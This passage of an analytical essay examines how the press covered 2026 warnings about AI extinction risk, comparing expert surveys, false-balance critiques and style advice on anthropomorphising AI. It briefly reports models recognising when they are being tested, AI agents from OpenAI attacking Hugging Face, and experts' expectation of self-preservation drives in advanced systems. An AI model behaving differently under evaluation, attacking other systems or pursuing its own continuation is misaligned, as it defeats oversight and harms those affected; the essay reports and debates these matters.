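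Some of this criticism is fair. The remark about the climate is relevant to how well Coxon judges scientific evidence, and his four months at Anthropic limit what he can know about the company, though he had worked at OpenAI before that. Mills's article for Axios quotes only Coxon, so readers get no second opinion on his claims.

But "zero evidence" is too strong. Coxon told Mills that models now routinely recognise when researchers are testing them, and he pointed to recent cyber incidents at several laboratories. Such incidents are good evidence that companies sometimes fail to control their systems, but they don't show that a future system could kill everyone, and reporters should have pressed him on that step. Bode also attacks the claim that software has become sentient and is considering whether to kill everyone, which doesn't appear in Stanciuc's or Mills's account of the warning.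 Coxon's argument was about companies racing to build systems that improve themselves, and such a system could be dangerous without being conscious.

The charge of marketing fits some speakers better than others. A chief executive who warns that his product may be too powerful and then proposes rules he would help write has an obvious conflict of interest, much larger than that of an employee who leaves before his shares vest. Bode's own account of Coxon's political remarks makes Coxon look less like part of a coordinated campaign, since a publicist would probably have told him to avoid talking about the climate.

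For other journalists, the main news was that people still at Anthropic had agreed with the researcher who resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, pointed out that researchers had left laboratories with similar warnings before, but that this time important members of staff publicly endorsed the warning. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, made the same case in a personal newsletter and added that The Wall Street Journal had run the story within hours. A week after the resignation, TIME led with the insiders' alarm in Perrigo (2026). *The AI Tipping Point* described a struggle to turn warnings into action.

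Stanciuc made the argument most fully. She wrote that Hubinger's statement came from the person responsible for the work, and was not a leak or a disgruntled former employee's complaint. It was also on the record. This is a convincing reason to report the statement prominently, whether or not he is right about the danger. If an airline's head of safety said there was a one in ten chance that its whole fleet would crash, editors would report the warning without waiting for a crash.

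The same reasoning doesn't make the estimate reliable. Hubinger gave a personal judgement, not a calculation, and public support from six insiders doesn't show what thousands of others think. In the post, Coxon made one claim about the danger and another about what AI developers believe. Reporters can't test the first directly, but they can investigate the second by asking more developers or consulting existing surveys of AI researchers.

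Several outlets tried to avoid both alarm and dismissal. A wire story on ABC News' website, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), presented the warnings as the revival of a long-running debate. Huxiu, after listing the seven insiders, cited research suggesting that extinction stories can steer public discussion towards the interests of a few technology companies. It advised readers to separate behaviour that researchers had observed from what they inferred and from imagined scenarios, which many of the headlines did not do.

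On New York public radio, Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker discussed in On the Media's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* how people who exaggerate or minimise AI's power risk misunderstanding the technology. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) of The Irish Times thought the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

Industry critics did reach large outlets in the following weeks. AI Now Institute's *Press* page lists 18 appearances and mentions between 8 October and 10 November. On 26 October The New York Times included the institute's Kate Brennan in a discussion of rules for AI companies. The same day, the paper also reported her colleague Boyan Milanov's view that companies were responsible for failing to apply standard cybersecurity measures. Khlaaf's criticism of extinction claims appeared in WIRED on 10 November, nine weeks after Coxon's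 post. The *Press* page leaves out stories that didn't quote the institute, so it can't be used to work out what share of the coverage such critics received. It also links to "The big tech defectors you're not hearing about", an article by Brian Merchant, the institute's journalist in residence.

None of these critics or defenders counted the coverage systematically. The evidence about September 2026 consists of selected clips, headlines and guest lists, and most of the clips were chosen to prove a point. It is enough to establish that the warnings led the news and that Coxon was unusually prominent, but not what share of the coverage was alarmist or what share of the people quoted came from industry.

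A content analysis of the evening newscasts would be practical, because Vanderbilt University's Television News Archive has recorded ABC, CBS and NBC since 1968. Researchers could take every AI story from August to October and record each speaker's current and former employers, financial interests and views. They would also need to record whether the reporter asked for evidence or included anyone who disagreed. The results would support Bode's complaint if insiders predicted extinction unchallenged in most of the stories. If most stories also included people who doubted the prediction, the accusation of panic would rest largely on a few dramatic openings.

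## Whether coverage reflects how experts disagree

Whether the press represents experts fairly depends on what experts believe, and researchers who survey them get different answers depending on whom they ask and how. The newest forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group that answers questions about AI in waves. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, its members estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. They gave one set of estimates for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and another for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. These are the median expert's answers:

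| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A headline reporting that experts see a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would need the words "by 2100, if progress is rapid" to be accurate. Such a catastrophe could leave most people alive, so the same experts would presumably give a lower figure for extinction.

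Noetel (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 participants completed three rounds in late 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each carried at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a post about the study, explains that an outcome counts as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025 alone, so an outcome could meet the financial threshold and still fall far short of human extinction.

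### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known figures on extinction itself date from October 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Of 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) replied. Each respondent received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

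| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Loss of control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so the figure in the last row should not be higher than the figure in the first. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine, but whatever the reason, respondents were not reporting careful calculations.

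The mean is about three times the median in the first row because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers and found that the middle 90 per cent ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. A reporter could therefore correctly write from this survey either that half of researchers put the risk at 5 per cent or less, or that the average estimate was 16 per cent.

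Some researchers object to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part but declined after reading them. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many were asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many other sceptics also declined, the published median is too high.

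AI Impacts, which ran the survey, gives good reasons in its *FAQ* to doubt that this happened often. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, most respondents were offered $50, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, so people who were already very worried about AI can't have produced that figure.

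That last result may also arise because people who have hardly considered the question write "5 per cent" when they mean "unlikely, but who knows". Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The survey is good evidence that most AI researchers don't rule out extinction, but much weaker evidence that they believe the chance is 5 per cent.

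It is also unclear how opinion has changed since. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but the median estimates for extinction stayed at 5 and 10 per cent. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said the results were coming soon.

### Who counts as an expert

A person can be an expert at building AI, studying its dangers or forecasting, but few people are experts at all three. Grace and colleagues chose researchers by where they had published, while LEAP included a wider range of experts. Of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), only 63 were computer scientists, while 97 worked on policy at think tanks and 60 were economists. In an earlier forecasting tournament cited by Kauk, domain experts' estimates of existential risk differed by roughly a factor of ten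 from those of superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events).

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) compared the views of different professions in one survey. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. On the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A newspaper would therefore report strong concern if it consulted only safety researchers, and mild scepticism if it consulted only people in industry.

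The gap is large, but the groups are very small. Every average Field gives for safety researchers is consistent with a group of seven, and most of these researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded his study.

Field also found that respondents who knew terms such as "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with different aims would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation) were more concerned. He suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the arguments. His own experiment gives this explanation little support, because participants who read a short text about AI risk hardly changed their minds. The link could just as well exist because worried people read more about what worries them. Safety researchers knew somewhat less about machine-learning methods than their colleagues did.

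In the largest of these surveys, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", instead of asking for probabilities. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 completed surveys, about 4 per cent of those invited. They sorted the answers by hand. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, fewer than named hype (5.1 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) or malicious use (10.6 per cent).

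In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the same team, answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". The survey doesn't quite support that. A researcher who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction this century may still worry most about the fake videos circulating now, and her views would be consistent with both surveys. The coders also had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0 per cent) and disempowerment (1.0 per cent). If no answer fell into more than one category, about 10 per cent of respondents named something close to catastrophic risk.

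Self-selection affects the answers far more than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending a Harvard event on the subject, using nearly the same question as the 2023 survey. Their median answer was already between 40 and 60 per cent before the event began. They weren't chosen as experts, but a reporter looking for interviewees at a conference on AI risk will meet a similarly self-selected group.

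### False balance and the climate comparison

Critics of AI coverage often borrow the idea of false balance from research on climate reporting. The classic study, *Balance as Bias* by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004), examined coverage of global warming in The New York Times, The Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and The Wall Street Journal from 1988 to 2002. About 53 per cent of the 636 articles sampled gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation alone could explain it. Another 35 per cent reported both views but stressed the human contribution.

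The journalists were following the ordinary professional rule of quoting both sides, which protects reporters from accusations of bias and spares them from having to decide who is right. But by 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the recent warming. Few climate scientists disagreed, so giving them equal space made them look like half the profession.

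On the main question about AI, which view has a majority among experts depends on where the reporter sets the cutoff. Grace and colleagues also asked 2,704 respondents how likely it was that AI able to outperform people at every task would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction.

| A researcher counts as "worried" if the estimate is | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| At least 5% | 58% |
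| At least 10% | 38% |
| At least 25% | about 10% |

A story that quotes one worried researcher and one who isn't worried comes close to the real division among experts by the first definition, but gives the worried side five times its share by the last. Critics therefore have to say what the experts disagree about before they can call the story falsely balanced.

The comparison is also imperfect because even unanimous agreement among AI researchers would carry less authority than the climate consensus did. Climate scientists were explaining a change that instruments had already measured, while AI researchers are forecasting something that has never happened and that involves technology that doesn't exist yet. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting.

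News stories can still create false balance, in the original sense, on questions where AI researchers lean heavily one way. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. A debate with one researcher on each side of that question would repeat the mistake of the climate stories, as would a debate about whether any serious AI researcher worries about extinction.

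### How two quotations hide the middle

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a survey finds the distribution in the middle column below, and 40 experts quoted in the news also give their estimates.

| Estimated chance of extinction | Surveyed experts | Quoted experts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 25% | 40% |
| 1% to 9% | 35% | 10% |
| 10% to 49% | 30% | 10% |
| 50% or more | 10% | 40% |

Among the surveyed experts, 65 per cent put the chance of extinction from AI between 1 and 49 per cent, but only 20 per cent of the quoted experts did. Experts who put it at 50 per cent or more are quoted at four times their share of the survey. Comparing only the proportion of experts at or above 10 per cent would mostly miss this difference, because they make up 40 per cent of the surveyed experts and 50 per cent of the quoted ones. Reporters could over-represent the extremes without favouring either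 side if, in most stories, they looked for one person who expects disaster and one who thinks the idea is absurd.

Quoting famous people causes a different distortion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists risk estimates from 11 prominent figures, from Yann LeCun at below 0.01 per cent to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 per cent. With each range replaced by its midpoint, the median is 20 per cent and the mean about 41 per cent, compared with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16 per cent in the 2023 survey. Ten of the 11 put the risk at 10 per cent or more, compared with between 41 and 51 per cent of the survey's respondents. None of the 11 gave a figure between 0.01 and 10 per cent, the range that contains the survey's median.

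The list is second-hand, draws partly on the campaign group PauseAI, and mixes different definitions of disaster, so these averages are rough. But the people on it resemble those a reporter would contact. Some, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, are famous largely because of their views on the risk. Others, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were famous for their research long before they began warning about it, and Canadian newspapers already named them far more often than other computer scientists. These people's views are untypical, so they are a poor guide to what their colleagues think, though they may still be right.

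A reporter who asks a chatbot for the expert view will get the opposite distortion, an answer that understates disagreement. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, so the problem may be getting worse. Kauk warns that AI systems may be conveying a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

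### Does the press exaggerate, neglect or polarise?

To compare coverage with expert opinion properly, researchers would need to know how the people quoted estimate the risk. Barakat, Vicsek and colleagues, and Dandurand and colleagues instead recorded names, employers or financial stakes, and a person's employer is a bad guide to their estimate. In Field's survey, industry staff were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the industry staff who made news in September 2026 were warning of extinction. The source counts can show that reporters relied on a narrow group, but not whether that group was more or less worried than the field.

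O'Donovan and colleagues contrast the 3 per cent of researchers who named existential risk as their greatest worry with the prominence of that risk in media and policy, but they didn't count any news coverage. Allaham and colleagues did, and in their 27-country corpus 3.45 per cent of the statements about AI's harms concerned existential risk. The close match is partly luck, because the categories differ and a count of statements gives a front-page story the same weight as a line on page 20. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that, up to October 2024, the press was far more preoccupied with extinction than researchers were.

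The charge of exaggeration is stronger for coverage in September 2026, when the warnings led the evening news. Farrier (2026), in *Please Stop It*, accused every major outlet of "breathless hyperbole". ABC told viewers of an estimate above 10 per cent within a decade, while the median estimate in a 2023 survey of researchers was 5 per cent within a century. The higher estimate was real and newsworthy, but viewers who heard it without the survey result could easily have taken it for the normal view in the field.

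On at least one question, the public is less worried about AI than experts are. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. If the press had exaggerated every danger from AI, one might expect the public to be more worried than the experts, though people may have read alarming stories and not believed them.

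Others think the press and the public still aren't alarmed enough. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, urged readers of The Nation to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". A 5 per cent chance of extinction would be an enormous danger, and existential risk came up in only about 3 per cent of the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues collected. But there is no agreed way to decide how much coverage a given probability deserves. Multiplying 5 per cent by the world's population gives 400 million expected deaths, and if coverage were proportional to expected deaths, newspapers would have room for little else. News also depends on events, and an estimate that stays at 5 per cent from one year to the next gives reporters little new to report.

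The complaint that the press neglects a risk is more plausible for catastrophic misuse. In the 2023 survey, 73 per cent of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, warranted substantial or extreme concern. Allaham and colleagues grouped this danger with lesser harms in both of their studies, so their published totals can't show whether the press gives it much attention.

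The third charge is that journalists reduce a range of expert views to two camps. Field found that certain beliefs tend to go together, and he describes two world views among experts, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent. But this doesn't show that experts fall into two groups. In his survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated. Those figures add up to 120 per cent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

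Other surveys also find that many experts hold views between the extremes. Among the 2023 respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 per cent still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Only a fifth of respondents chose "much slower" or "much faster" when asked what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues in which the largest group, 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, says that "researchers do not speak with one voice". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* does report sharp disagreement over how likely catastrophe is, but experts can differ by degree without forming two sides.

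Dividing AI researchers into two camps would therefore misrepresent them, but it is less certain how often the press does this. In the five British articles from 2023 that Horváthová read closely, the more common fault was nearly the opposite. The articles tended to merge academics and executives into a single group of "experts". In September 2026, much of the reported conflict was between the laboratories and the president, which is a real political division but provides little evidence about researchers.

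Reporters have practical reasons for preferring strong views. A story may have room for only two quotations and be due that afternoon. A named scientist who says that AI will kill everyone, or that this is nonsense, makes a livelier quotation than one who thinks it probably won't happen but wouldn't rule it out. The thousands who answered surveys did so anonymously, so reporters can't quote them by name. The easiest remedy is to add a sentence on the range of opinion. For example, in a 2023 survey with a 15 per cent response rate, half of the researchers who answered put the risk at 5 per cent or less, and about one in twenty put it at 70 per cent or more.

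### Advice on describing AI behaviour

How reporters describe AI systems also affects which experts seem to be right. In September 2026 the Associated Press warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". It advised them to explain instead what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. Anika Collier Navaroli endorsed the warning in *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, a 22 October advice column in Columbia Journalism Review. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, she had lost count of the stories about AI agents "going rogue". She argued that humanlike language hides the companies' responsibility for flaws that people designed into the systems.

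In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) advise writers to notice words that make software sound human, replace them with descriptions of what people build or use it to do, and practise until this becomes a habit. "The chatbot lied to customers" might become "the company's chatbot gave customers false information". They admit that the replacements can be longer and a little clunky, which is a problem in a headline.

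Several writers connect describing AI in human terms with alarm about it. Davis's *AI needs a new vocabulary*, in the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, argues that this language can exaggerate the threat. Weatherby (2026), in *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They’re Human*, traces the problem to AI researchers, whose talk of models that "cheat" ends up in headlines. A reporter may therefore quote a laboratory accurately and still pass on a misleading metaphor. But Weatherby sees no harm in calling a chatbot "you".

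The Associated Press's reminder provoked an angry response, and *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) mocked that response. But the reminder is open to serious objections. Whether language models understand anything is disputed, and a style rule based on the view that they don't favours one side. Experts in Field's survey were divided on related questions about future systems, with 37 per cent agreeing that AIs will be tools without goals of their own and 51 per cent agreeing that sufficiently advanced ones will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. If reporters may never write that a system pursued a goal, they will struggle to explain what the second group is worried about.

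Putting people back into the sentence can also mislead. "OpenAI attacked Hugging Face" holds the company responsible but suggests that someone there ordered the attack. "OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face" still names the company and is closer to what happened.

Navaroli's main analogy also weakens her argument. She compares the agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi without help, having learned on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. She is right that it would sound silly to say the child had escaped containment, but the child did find a way to get what it wanted that the adults hadn't anticipated. That is close to what safety researchers fear from AI, and software doesn't have to be alive to do it. In the 2023 survey, 82 per cent of researchers thought it likely or very likely that some AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to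 achieve goals.

For technical help, Navaroli suggests that reporters ask colleagues with degrees in computer or data science and read critical scholars such as Eryk Salvaggio and Emily Bender. These scholars are useful correctives to company language. But Bender was among the best-known opponents of the 2023 pause letter, so a reporter who consulted only critics like her would still hear from a narrow selection of experts.
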